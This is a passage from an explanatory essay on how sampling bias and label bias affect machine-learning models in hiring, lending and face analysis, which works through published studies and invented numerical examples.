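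By contrast, the supervised model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants selected, compared with the recruiters' choices. Yet its label was arguably closer to what the firm wanted than a recruiter's quick judgement. The hospital result went in the opposite direction, with a closer label raising the share of Black patients. Li and colleagues compared a model with people, though, so the drop in their study isn't purely an effect of the label.

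Black and Hispanic people submitted 13% of applications and made up under 5% of hires. The firm hired roughly 530 people, so fewer than 30 were Black or Hispanic. That is very little evidence about which Black and Hispanic applicants would succeed. Their low share of hires could reflect prejudice among the interviewers, differences in how well applicants matched the firm's criteria, or both.

### How good were the applicants they chose?

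The hiring rates in the table's last row are partly estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people whom the models selected. Li and colleagues filled the gaps with the outcomes of interviewed applicants who had similar features. This works only if recruiters were not rejecting weak applicants for reasons missing from the data. That assumption is plausible because the recruiters never met applicants and saw little that the researchers did not.

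The researchers could also test it, because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden weaknesses, the applicants who got past the strict ones should have done better in interviews, but they did not.

Another comparison used only applicants the firm had interviewed, so the outcomes were known. The researchers trained a third model to imitate the recruiters' decisions and compared the top half of its ranking with the top half of the supervised model's. The firm hired 16.7% of the applicants who were only in the supervised model's top half and 7.5% of those who were only in the imitation model's. A model trained to copy recruiters would have learned their decisions fairly well and still picked worse candidates by the firm's own standard.

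The random assignment also let the researchers study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. The firm hired an estimated 8.5% of those the exploration model scored high and 6.3% of those it scored low. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Judging by the published standard errors, chance could explain either difference, so the evidence on quality is weaker for this group. The supervised model's scores showed a clearer racial pattern. Black and Hispanic people made up 4.5% of the borderline applicants it scored high and 13.9% of those it scored low.

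The exploration model's results suggest that the supervised model missed good Black and Hispanic candidates. Both models began with the same data, labels and predictions, so the uncertainty bonus explains why they diverged. Black and Hispanic applicants made up almost six times as large a share of the exploration model's selections. Its estimated hiring rate was 27%, only five percentage points lower, but that is an average over everyone it selected and does not show how the Black and Hispanic applicants did. Their share of the selections did not fall as new outcomes arrived, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that these applicants were doing well enough. The researchers also acknowledge seeing no evidence that either model learned during those 16 months.

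In a simulation of a longer period of change, Black applicants became steadily more likely to succeed during 2018, until the firm would have hired every one of them. The exploration model soon adjusted and selected almost nobody else. The supervised model took much longer because it rarely selected Black applicants and so received little data on their success. When the simulated quality of a minority group fell instead, the exploration model sharply reduced the number it chose.

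Two other policies show that the effects of a repair are hard to predict. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploration model, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell from 24.3% to 14.1%, while the Asian share rose from 42.6% to 63.3%. Most applicants were Asian, so removing that shared trait made Asian applicants look more unusual, and the model gave them larger exploration bonuses. The researchers also made the supervised model select each group in proportion to its share of the applicants. The estimated hiring rate then dropped to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They think this happened because the quota applied to every batch of 100 applicants, regardless of how strong the candidates in it were.

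Li and colleagues can show what happens when a firm keeps its label and changes which applicants enter the data, but not whether the label is fair, because managers decide whom to hire and may be prejudiced. Exploration would not correct that, just as collecting more women's files did not help the invented employer. The researchers also looked at performance ratings for 180 of the people hired and promotions for 233. Applicants whom recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get top ratings, while the two models' scores were either positively related to later performance or not clearly related to it. These samples are small and include only people the firm chose, and ratings and promotions also depend on managers' judgement.

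## Credit models that see only approved borrowers repay

A lender that wants a model to judge loan applications must first choose what the model should predict. Its files show which applicants it approved and which of those repaid. A model trained on approvals reproduces the lender's past decisions, including any prejudice in them. Repayment is closer to what the lender wants to know, but this label is missing for everyone the lender turned down, because they had no loan to repay.

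### How one unfair decision distorts both labels

Li and colleagues faced the same problem, known as selective labels, with job interviews. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, child welfare and financial auditing. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden, such as an illness that no doctor tested for, from outcomes that occur only after a favourable decision, such as loan repayment. Whether a rejected applicant would have repaid depends partly on the size and interest rate the loan would have had.

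Selective labels connect label bias with sampling bias. The true target, Y*, is whether an applicant would repay. If the developer uses approval as the recorded label, Y, every applicant is in the data, and an unfair refusal is a wrong label. If the developer uses repayment, Y is close to Y*, but only approved applicants are in the data (S = 1), so an unfair refusal removes the applicant from the sample.

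The two labels can produce opposite errors. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have identical files, and 70 in each group would repay. A loan officer interviews them all and can partly tell who is reliable. He approves 60 men, of whom 48 repay. He is stricter with women and approves only 20, of whom 19 repay. A model trained on approvals scores the men at 60% and the women at 20%. A model trained on repayment scores the men at 80% and the women at 95%, because the few women he approved were unusually reliable. The correct score is 70% for both. A developer who fills in the missing repayment data by counting every rejected applicant as a defaulter gets 48% for the men and 19% for the women, which is label bias again.

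The repayment model goes wrong here because the officer used information that wasn't in the files. If he had used only the files, approved and rejected applicants with identical files would have been equally likely to repay, and the model's estimates would have been right on average. But the model would still have had no repayment data for any type of file he always rejected.

### What 200 borrowers reveal about 1,000 applicants

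Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, the lender approves 200, and 20 of those default. The default rate among approved borrowers is 10%. The rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2% (20 in 1,000), if all 800 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 82% (820 in 1,000), if all of them would have defaulted. More records collected the same way do not narrow this range.

The range of possible default rates is widest for the group the lender refuses most often. Suppose 500 of the applicants live in the north of a city and 500 in the south, and the lender approved 150 northerners and 50 southerners. If 10% of the borrowers in each area default, a check on approved borrowers shows no difference between the areas. But the default rate for all northern applicants could be anywhere from 3% to 73%, and for all southern applicants from 1% to 91%. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) argues more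 generally that fairness guarantees for a selected population may not hold for the people the model is later used to assess.

Real lenders' records can leave ranges just as wide. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 applications to LendingClub, an American online lender, which issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. Of the loans, 8,644 (16.2%) ended in default. The same arithmetic as above puts the default rate for all applicants between 2.2% and 88.6%. Neither extreme is plausible, because lenders can usually pick out risky applicants to some extent, but narrowing the range requires an assumption or new data.

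### Remedies and what they assume

A lender can observe the missing outcomes by approving some rejected applicants at random. Suppose the lender in the invented example lends to 80 of the 800 rejected applicants, chosen by lottery, and 23 of them default. That implies about 230 defaults among all 800, and 250 among the 1,000 applicants, or 25%, with a standard error of about 4 points. The lender has to assume that the winners are typical of the rejected applicants, which a fair lottery ensures if they all take the loan, and that future applicants will resemble them. The lender also has to absorb the 23 defaults, which is more than it had on its 200 ordinary loans.

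Borrowers also select themselves, because a loan at a bank such as Australia's CommBank is funded only if the applicant accepts the bank's terms. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) reports that people from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of CommBank's loan applications but 19.7% of the applications that were funded.

A lender can also reweight the approvals it has already made. It weights each borrower by 1/p, where p is the chance that it would approve someone with the same features. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applicants have strong files and the other 800 have weak ones. The lender approved 160 of the strong files (p = 0.8), and 8 of those borrowers defaulted. It approved 40 of the weak files (p = 0.05), and 12 of those borrowers defaulted. The reweighted number of defaults is 8/0.8 + 12/0.05 = 10 + 240 = 250, which is again 25%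 of the 1,000 applicants.

This calculation assumes that the 40 approved applicants with weak files are typical of all 800. If the lender chose them because they impressed a loan officer, the others are probably riskier and 25% is too low. Small values of p also make the result unstable. One more default among those 40 borrowers would raise the estimate by two percentage points. Reweighting also requires p to be above zero, so it can't be used for the 180,903 LendingClub applicants with credit scores below 660. They were 46% of the total, and the company issued no loans to them.

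A third approach uses the files of rejected applicants to fill in their missing outcomes, as Li and colleagues did for people whom the firm never interviewed. In its simplest form, a model trained on approved borrowers predicts whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and the developer treats those predictions as outcomes. Like Li and colleagues' method, this approach assumes that the files contain every reason for the rejections.

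*Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) combines all three approaches. Its method learns a compact description of every applicant that leaves out group membership, reweights the known outcomes and keeps giving everyone some chance of approval. The researchers tested it on simulated university admissions, where the university sees grades only for the students it admits and the grades themselves are biased. After 200 rounds of decisions, the method came close to the best possible fair policy. A version without the initial training on files without known outcomes was less fair and less stable. The method assumes that the true target is equally common in every group. This is a natural assumption about students' potential, but it is harder to defend for loan repayment, which depends on income and savings.

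A lender can easily mistake a model's agreement with its past decisions for evidence that those decisions were right. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia, trained on approved applicants. The paper used the model to score rejected applicants, found none in the low-risk category and concluded that the rejections reflected genuine risk. But it had no repayment records for the rejected businesses. The lender and the model would also have agreed if both had mistaken a harmless feature of a bank statement for a sign of risk.

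*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reexamines the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. Earlier researchers, including the paper's author, had used a statistical correction to estimate risk among rejected applicants. The paper argues that the bank's data do not determine the quantity this correction is meant to adjust for. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when a lender repeatedly retrains a model with such corrections, accuracy can rise while recall (the true positive rate) collapses. This is possible because defaults are rare. At the German bank, a model that predicted repayment for every borrower would be 96% accurate but would find none of the defaulters.

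### People refused by one lender and approved by another

Some applicants whom one lender rejects get the same loan elsewhere. In *Measuring Fairness in the US Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2024) used these applicants to study how closely refusals correspond to repayment. They searched about 207 million American mortgage applications for nearly identical ones that probably came from the same person, and estimated that 92% of the matches were correct. If at least one of an applicant's applications was approved and led to a loan, they could check whether the borrower fell more than 90 days behind within two years.

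Among applicants who did not default, more than two thirds of Black applicants had been refused at least once, compared with about half of white applicants, a difference of 17.4 percentage points. Black applicants who repaid were about as likely to have been refused at least once as Black applicants who defaulted. A model trained on these lenders' approval decisions would therefore learn from labels that understate Black applicants' creditworthiness more than white applicants', which is label bias.

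Lenders could produce such a label without holding Black applicants to a higher standard. Among the mortgages that Elzayn and colleagues could follow, 8.3% of Black borrowers' loans ended in default, compared with 2.3% of white borrowers' loans. A lender may refuse an applicant with a 10% risk of default, even though she will probably repay. If a larger share of Black applicants than white applicants have risks of that size, lenders using the same cut-off for everyone will refuse a larger share of the Black applicants who would have repaid.

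Elzayn and colleagues also looked at people with one approval and one refusal, who should be close to the cut-off. In this group, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, the opposite of what would be expected if lenders were stricter with Black applicants. One possible reason is that programmes to widen home ownership had lowered the cut-off. Another is that default models that don't use race underestimate the risk of Black applicants. Neither test covers people whom every lender refused, so the selective-labels problem remains for the applicants about whom least is known.

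### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found another way to estimate whether rejected mortgage applicants would have defaulted. A person who is refused a mortgage usually has a credit card or a car loan, and a credit bureau records whether she keeps up the payments. Blattner and Nelson used anonymised TransUnion credit reports for 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017, linked to marketing data and property records. They counted a mortgage applicant as a defaulter if she fell at least 90 days behind on another loan within two years. This assumes that a person who defaults on a card or car loan is also likely to default on a mortgage, and among approved applicants the two kinds of default were highly correlated.

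The researchers tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who kept up payments above a randomly chosen defaulter. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for racial and ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for the rest. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses, and used the credit bureau's estimates of income.

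They then built their own models from the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities. Giving the groups equal weight in training did not meaningfully narrow the gap, as it should have if the cause was too few minority borrowers in the data. Training a separate model for each group made no meaningful difference either, though it should have helped if the groups needed different formulas.

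The contents of the files mattered much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score also predicted less well for people with a severe default in the past, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have one. Blattner and Nelson sorted the files into nine types and calculated that if each type were equally informative for everyone, the gap for minority applicants would be 0.025 instead of 0.054. Across their two comparisons, the mix of files explained 46% to 53% of the gap.

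Chen and colleagues described this kind of fault in the features, but past selection may have helped cause it. People who were refused loans have fewer accounts, so lenders know less about them the next time they apply. Blattner and Nelson suggest that this can continue indefinitely, although they did not follow borrowers long enough to show it.

The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no recorded default. Part of it could be a label problem, if some groups borrow more from lenders that don't report missed payments to the main credit bureaus. The researchers added data on payday loans, which are small, short-term and expensive, but the gap did not shrink. This weakens the label explanation, though other unreported debts could still play a role. Minority and low-income workers tend to have less stable earnings, which could instead explain the gap by making a first default harder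 to predict from any credit file.

### What an inaccurate score costs

A lender that knows a score is noisy should give it less weight. In Blattner and Nelson's model of lending, simplified here to a single score, the lender estimates an applicant's quality as

w × her score + (1 − w) × the average for applicants like her

The weight w is h/(h + h₀), where h is 1 divided by the variance of the score's noise and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of true quality. Suppose applicants average 600, the lender requires an estimate of at least 660, and a woman scores 720. If the two variances are equal, w is one half and her estimate is 660, just enough for the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. With that much more noise, w would fall to about 0.17 and her estimate to about 620, so the lender would refuse her even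 though her score is the same.

Fitting the model required knowing how borderline applicants repay, and the timing of bank exams provided something close to randomised approval. Federal regulators examine banks under the Community Reinvestment Act to see whether they lend in poorer areas, and banks lend more there shortly before an exam. The extra loans go to people who would otherwise have just missed out. If ten extra loans bring three extra defaults, for example, the borderline default rate is 30%. The estimates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, so this test found little difference at the cut-off, unlike the one by Elzayn and colleagues. It relies on the timing of exams being unrelated to local demand for loans.

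In the fitted model, lenders approve about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. Making the score as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else raises their approval rate by 8 percentage points, which closes about half the gap. The other half remains because the simulation does not change differences in default risk, some of which may come from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market. For low-income applicants, better scores raise approvals by only 0.8 points, because they also identify more people who should not have received a loan. The paper's abstract says that equal precision can halve the approval gap for disadvantaged groups, but the paper's results support that only for minorities.

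### Who gains from a more flexible model

A lender can also change the model while keeping the same labels and files. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional default models with machine-learning models on American mortgages. A machine-learning model might change a group's predicted risk by capturing more complicated relationships between the features and default (flexibility), or by inferring a borrower's race from other features (triangulation). Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new models, and the researchers attributed this mostly to flexibility.

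An invented example shows how that can happen even when every prediction is accurate. A simple model assigns a 6% risk of default to each of 100 white and 100 Black borrowers. A flexible model assigns a 2% risk to half of the 200 and a 10% risk to the other half, and the low-risk half contains 60 white borrowers and 40 Black borrowers. The average predicted risk falls to 5.2% for white borrowers and rises to 6.8% for Black borrowers, so a lender that prices loans by risk now charges Black borrowers more on average.

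The effect on approvals depends on the highest risk the lender accepts. If the limit is 5%, the simple model approves none of the 100 Black borrowers and the flexible model approves 40. If the limit is 8%, the simple model approves all 100 and the flexible model rejects 60. In their summary on VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, Fuster and colleagues report that the unequal effects appeared strongly in interest rates, while machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups in decisions about who gets a mortgage. But Blattner and Nelson cite a 2020 version of the paper for the risk that flexible models reduce approvals for these groups.

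Both kinds of model learned from the same default records, so neither label bias nor a change in the sample can explain the new gap in interest rates. The finding about approvals is less certain because those records cover only mortgages that lenders had granted. A lender that used a flexible model to approve people it once refused would have no past outcomes with which to check its predictions about them.

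## Face analysis that failed on darker-skinned women

People can usually check whether a program has classified a face correctly, whereas a lender may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In the best-known case of apparent sampling bias, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a woman or a man. Two of the three misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women but almost no lighter-skinned men. The usual explanation is that the companies trained their software on too few pictures of darker-skinned women, which is plausible, but Buolamwini and Gebru never saw the training data.

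### The audit

They first examined two existing benchmarks, sets of labelled pictures that developers use to measure accuracy. They sorted the faces with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin into six types, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, 79.6% of the people were lighter-skinned and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, the figures were 86.2% and 7.4%.

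Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced benchmark from the official photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of their members of parliament were women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set. Three people labelled the pictures, using names, titles and appearance to decide each person's sex, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin types.

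In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the error rates.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
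| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines the error rate as 1 minus the positive predictive value, which would make it the share of "female" or "male" verdicts that were wrong. The totals add up only if it is the share of each group that the software misclassified, so the table should be read that way.)

IBM's program misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women as men, and about one of the 385 lighter-skinned men as a woman. With 271 darker-skinned women, the standard error of their error rate is about 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

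A developer who looked only at the overall error rate on the older benchmarks would have missed much of this. If IBM's program had made errors at the same rate for each group on a set with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12%.

### What the audit could not show

The companies did not describe their training data in their documentation. The make-up of the benchmarks IJB-A and Adience is circumstantial evidence about that data, because it shows what collections of faces looked like at the time. LFW, another widely used collection, consists of photos of celebrities and was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. But IJB-A and Adience are test sets, and nothing in the audit connects them to the three companies' training.

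Part of the error could come from the decision threshold, the score at which a program switches from one answer to the other. On darker faces, Face++ misclassified about 93 women but only two men. A lower threshold for the answer "female" would have corrected some of the 93 and misclassified some more men. Face++ returned a label without a score, so the published result can't show how many women would have been corrected for each additional man misclassified.

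The threshold is a weaker explanation for the other two products. IBM's and Microsoft's programs both made more errors on darker-skinned men and women than on lighter-skinned people of the same sex. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so both programs must have been worse at telling darker-skinned women and men apart. A shortage of darker faces in the training data would cause this, but so would poorer photographs of darker-skinned people.

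To check whether differences between countries' photographs explained the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where picture quality was consistent and the parliament included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there, Face++'s 36.0% and IBM's 33.1%. None of the programs misclassified a lighter-skinned woman, although the sample included only about 27 such women. Differences between countries' photographs therefore can't be the main cause of the gap. Lighting could still contribute, because default camera settings often expose lighter skin better, and a photographer using the same settings for everyone could lose detail in darker faces.

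"Gender Shades" also suggests that skin colour may not fully explain the errors. Darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting oneself as a woman or a man, that were rare in the training data. This would still be sampling bias, but a developer who counted only skin types might miss it.

### The products after the audit

The companies soon released new versions, and Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested them on the same benchmark in *Actionable Auditing*. They reported that overall error had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points, and that error for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 points within seven months of the first audit. The 30.4-point fall must belong to Face++ or IBM, because Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had started at only 20.8%, and would have left that company's error rate at about 4%.

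Such a quick improvement counts against the idea that darker-skinned women's faces are inherently hard to classify. It is also what one would expect if the companies had added more pictures of such women to their training data. But a new threshold or a better model could also have helped lower the error rates, and because the benchmark was public, a company could have tuned its product to do well on it.

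Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, close to the original three companies' initial rates. The industry as a whole had apparently not solved the problem, so the publicity probably contributed to the original three's improvement. The comparison would be stronger with earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos.

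### Matching faces is a different task

A gender classifier assigns a single picture to one of two categories. A face matcher compares two pictures to determine whether they show the same person. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the lists are and reports a match if the similarity reaches a threshold. Usually, neither person was in its training data. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complain that people widely cited two studies of gender classifiers as evidence against face matching, which neither study had tested.

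Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. They separately measured false positives, in which the software matches pictures of two different people, and false negatives, in which it fails to match two pictures of the same person. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100.

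For most algorithms, false positives were most common among people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China, including Megvii's, did not have the higher rate for East Asians. The table compares an algorithm from Imperial College London with one from Yitu, a Shanghai company. It shows false matches per 100,000 comparisons between different men aged 36 to 50 from the same country. The researchers set each algorithm's threshold to give about three false matches per 100,000 comparisons on a separate set of American mugshots.

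| Men born in | Imperial College | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3 | 3 |
| China | 100 | 3 |
| Nigeria | 47 | 11 |
| Somalia | 680 | 250 |

Yitu had said in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals, which fits the sampling explanation well. An older result in O'Toole's *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* also fits it well. At the strict settings that security uses require, a combination of Western algorithms recognised white faces more accurately than East Asian ones, and a combination of East Asian algorithms did the reverse.

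But a developer's location is only a rough guide to its training data, and NIST's results don't fit a simple version of the explanation. Deepglint and SenseTime are also Chinese companies, yet their algorithms had raised false positive rates for East Asians. The few algorithms that Grother and colleagues understood to come from India and Bangladesh showed no comparable benefit for South Asians. Yitu's algorithm also had a much lower false positive rate than Imperial's for Nigerian men, which a large stock of Chinese photographs would not by itself explain. Yitu's model design may have helped, or its training data may also have included many pictures of Africans. Grother and colleagues did not train any algorithms or try to establish causes.

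### Training on different mixtures of faces

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) chose the training data themselves, so they could observe its effect directly. They used a public collection with 7,000 people in each of four categories, which its makers called African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained face matchers on different selections from this collection and tested each one on 6,000 pairs of pictures per category from another collection. The table gives the share of pairs that their most accurate type of model judged correctly.

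| Faces used in training | African pairs | Asian pairs | Caucasian pairs | Indian pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African only | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian only | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian only | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian only | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Equal numbers of all four | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% |

The last row comes from a smaller training set, with 5,000 people in total and 18 pictures of each, so it is better to compare how much the numbers vary within each row than how high they are.

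Leaving a group out of the training data could greatly reduce accuracy on that group. Accuracy on pairs of African faces was 85.5% after training on African faces, but between 58.6% and 71.5% after training on any other single category. That difference would be hard to explain if the sampling explanation were wrong.

Equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy, though. The model trained on the balanced set was still 9 points more accurate on Caucasian pairs than on African or Asian ones. Models trained only on Caucasian or only on African faces even judged Asian pairs more accurately than a model trained only on Asian faces. Part of the reason may be that faces typically filled more of the frame in the Asian and Indian training pictures than in the test pictures. A training set can therefore include plenty of people from a group but an untypical selection of pictures of them. This is also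 sampling bias, but adding more people with the same kind of pictures would not fix it.

The number of pictures per person also mattered. The researchers started with 2,500 people in each category and 10 pictures of each person, then compared two ways of adding 12,500 pictures to one category. Adding five more pictures of each person already in the set nearly always raised accuracy more than adding 10 pictures each of 1,250 new people.

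Gwilliam and colleagues argue that some unequal mixtures are fairer than a balanced one. With 30% African faces and about 23% from each other category, overall accuracy stayed at 74.8%, while the variance of the four categories' accuracies, their measure of bias, fell from 13.5 to 8.2. However, they tried 22 unequal mixtures in which every category supplied between 23% and 30% of the people, and 21 had a lower variance than the balanced set, including one with extra Caucasian faces. Since a larger share of either African or Caucasian faces seemed to reduce bias, the balanced model was probably unusually uneven by chance, which weakens the evidence for their argument. The evidence that balance fails to equalise accuracy is stronger, because in all 22 mixtures the model was at least 7 percentage points more accurate on Caucasian pairs than on its worst category.

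They measured accuracy over all pairs, which combines false positives and false negatives, so their results can't be compared directly with NIST's false match rates. They also cite earlier work in which accuracy still differed between men and women after researchers had balanced the data.

### Photographs and thresholds

Picture quality affected the two kinds of matching error differently in NIST's tests. American police take mugshots with equipment and rules meant to produce good pictures of people of every race, and in those the false negative rate was lowest for Black people. In photographs from border crossings, where there is less time and control, false negatives were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. A better camera or better lighting could therefore remove some of the difference without any change to the training data. (Part of the mugshot result may instead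 reflect how much time had passed between the pictures.)

False positives persisted even with better pictures. The large differences between countries in the table above come from good-quality portraits that people submitted with applications for immigration benefits.

Almost every matching system uses one threshold for everyone, which can turn a moderate difference in scores into a large difference in errors. Suppose that the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for one group and on 1 for another. With a threshold of 4, the software wrongly matches about 3 pairs in 100,000 in the first group and about 135 in the second. Raising the threshold to 5 lowers the second group's rate to about 3 in 100,000, but the software then misses more true matches in both groups.

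### A police system in Britain

That choice became a public dispute in Britain in December 2025. According to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, trained operators in all police forces use this software to search the Police National Database. The government had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, which sets British measurement standards, to test it. According to Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, the false positive rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that wrongly suggest a match, was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

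These rates depend on how the police set the software. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the Home Office admitted the technology was biased when "operating on certain settings". Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year, and that police forces had argued against a measure to address it because it gave them fewer potential suspects. A higher threshold would have that drawback. The data regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only that winter, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called the delay disappointing.

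Like *Gender Shades*, the British test measured a product's output, so it does not show why the rates differ. A gap of more than a hundredfold could come from a shortage of Black and Asian faces in training, from the threshold, or from both. The remedy may not require new training data. Idemia supplies the software intended for a new national matching service, which the Home Office evaluated in *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025). In 2019 Grother and colleagues found no detectable differences in false positives for some search algorithms, including Idemia's. They noted that a search algorithm can use the other faces in the database to reduce such differences, which a program comparing only two pictures can't do.

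### Newer test pictures

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in 2025, is a much more detailed test set than the parliamentary photographs. It has about 10,000 pictures of nearly 2,000 people from 81 countries and territories, who consented to take part and reported their own details, including ancestry and pronouns. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her", which Sony's researchers linked to the greater variety of their hairstyles. Training data with equal numbers of women and men could therefore still have too few examples of many hairstyles that women wear. Buolamwini and Gebru had made a similar suggestion about how people present themselves, but a test that records only sex and skin type could not have detected the link to hairstyles.

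### Weddings in India and Pakistan

The same thing happens with pictures of objects and events. Suresh and Guttag describe a classifier that was worse at recognizing bridegrooms in pictures from India or Pakistan. Only about 2% of the pictures in its training set, ImageNet, came from India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people.

The label "bridegroom" is as correct for an Indian man in a turban and garlands as for an American in a dark suit. But a model trained mostly on pictures of bridegrooms in suits will learn to identify them by their suits. Adding pictures of Indian weddings should help, as long as they cover the range of what bridegrooms there wear, while adding more American ones would not. An ordinary test would not reveal the failure. If its pictures of bridegrooms follow ImageNet's proportions, about two in every 100 will be Indian, and a model could misclassify both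 and still score 98%.

### Why correct labels were easy to get

Buolamwini and Gebru relied on three people, a dermatologist and some government websites to establish the correct labels. NIST could use official records of who was in each photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru's gender labels aren't perfect, because the three companies never explained whether their software was meant to detect sex or gender identity, and someone's appearance may be a poor guide to either. But the people labelling the parliamentary photographs could use names and titles, and nothing suggests that they mistook a third of the darker-skinned women for men.

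Outsiders could show that the software was wrong without the companies' help because the right answers were available. By contrast, an outsider who sent a résumé to Amazon's tool and learned its star rating would have had no correct rating to compare it with.

A developer can collect more pictures of darker-skinned women and label them correctly at little cost, whether or not anyone has ever hired the women or approved them for a loan. By contrast, an employer who collects more women's applications also collects more of the same managers' decisions. A lender that wants more repayment records from a group it has usually refused must first lend to that group and accept the losses.

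Even with correct labels, a shortage of examples may do less harm in hiring or lending than in face analysis. A face matcher must learn from pixels which details distinguish people, and those details can differ between groups. A credit model uses a few facts, such as income and missed payments, which may predict repayment similarly for everyone. Blattner and Nelson found that giving minority borrowers equal weight in training barely narrowed the gap in accuracy. Under-representation also often matters little in experiments on tabular data, where each row lists such facts about one person.

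## Experiments that add one kind of bias at a time

Some researchers take a dataset they are willing to treat as fair, add one known bias to the training portion, and test the model on unaltered records. If a gap between groups appears, they know what caused it. In the cases from hospitals, employers, lenders and face-analysis companies, researchers instead started with a biased model and tried to work out what was wrong with its data.

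### Removing people or changing their labels

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues added one kind of bias at a time to five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. They used the Adult census table on income twice, once to compare women with men and once to compare unmarried people with married people. This gave them eight pairings of a dataset with a disadvantaged group.

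The researchers created sampling bias by randomly removing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They created label bias by changing 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative. For example, a woman who earned more than $50,000 was relabeled as a low earner. They trained each model ten times and measured the equal opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The models did not receive group membership as a feature.

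The table gives the average gaps. The last column shows how well the other features predict who belongs to the group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Undamaged data | Group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled | Group revealed by other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women (Adult) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
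| Income, unmarried people (Adult) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
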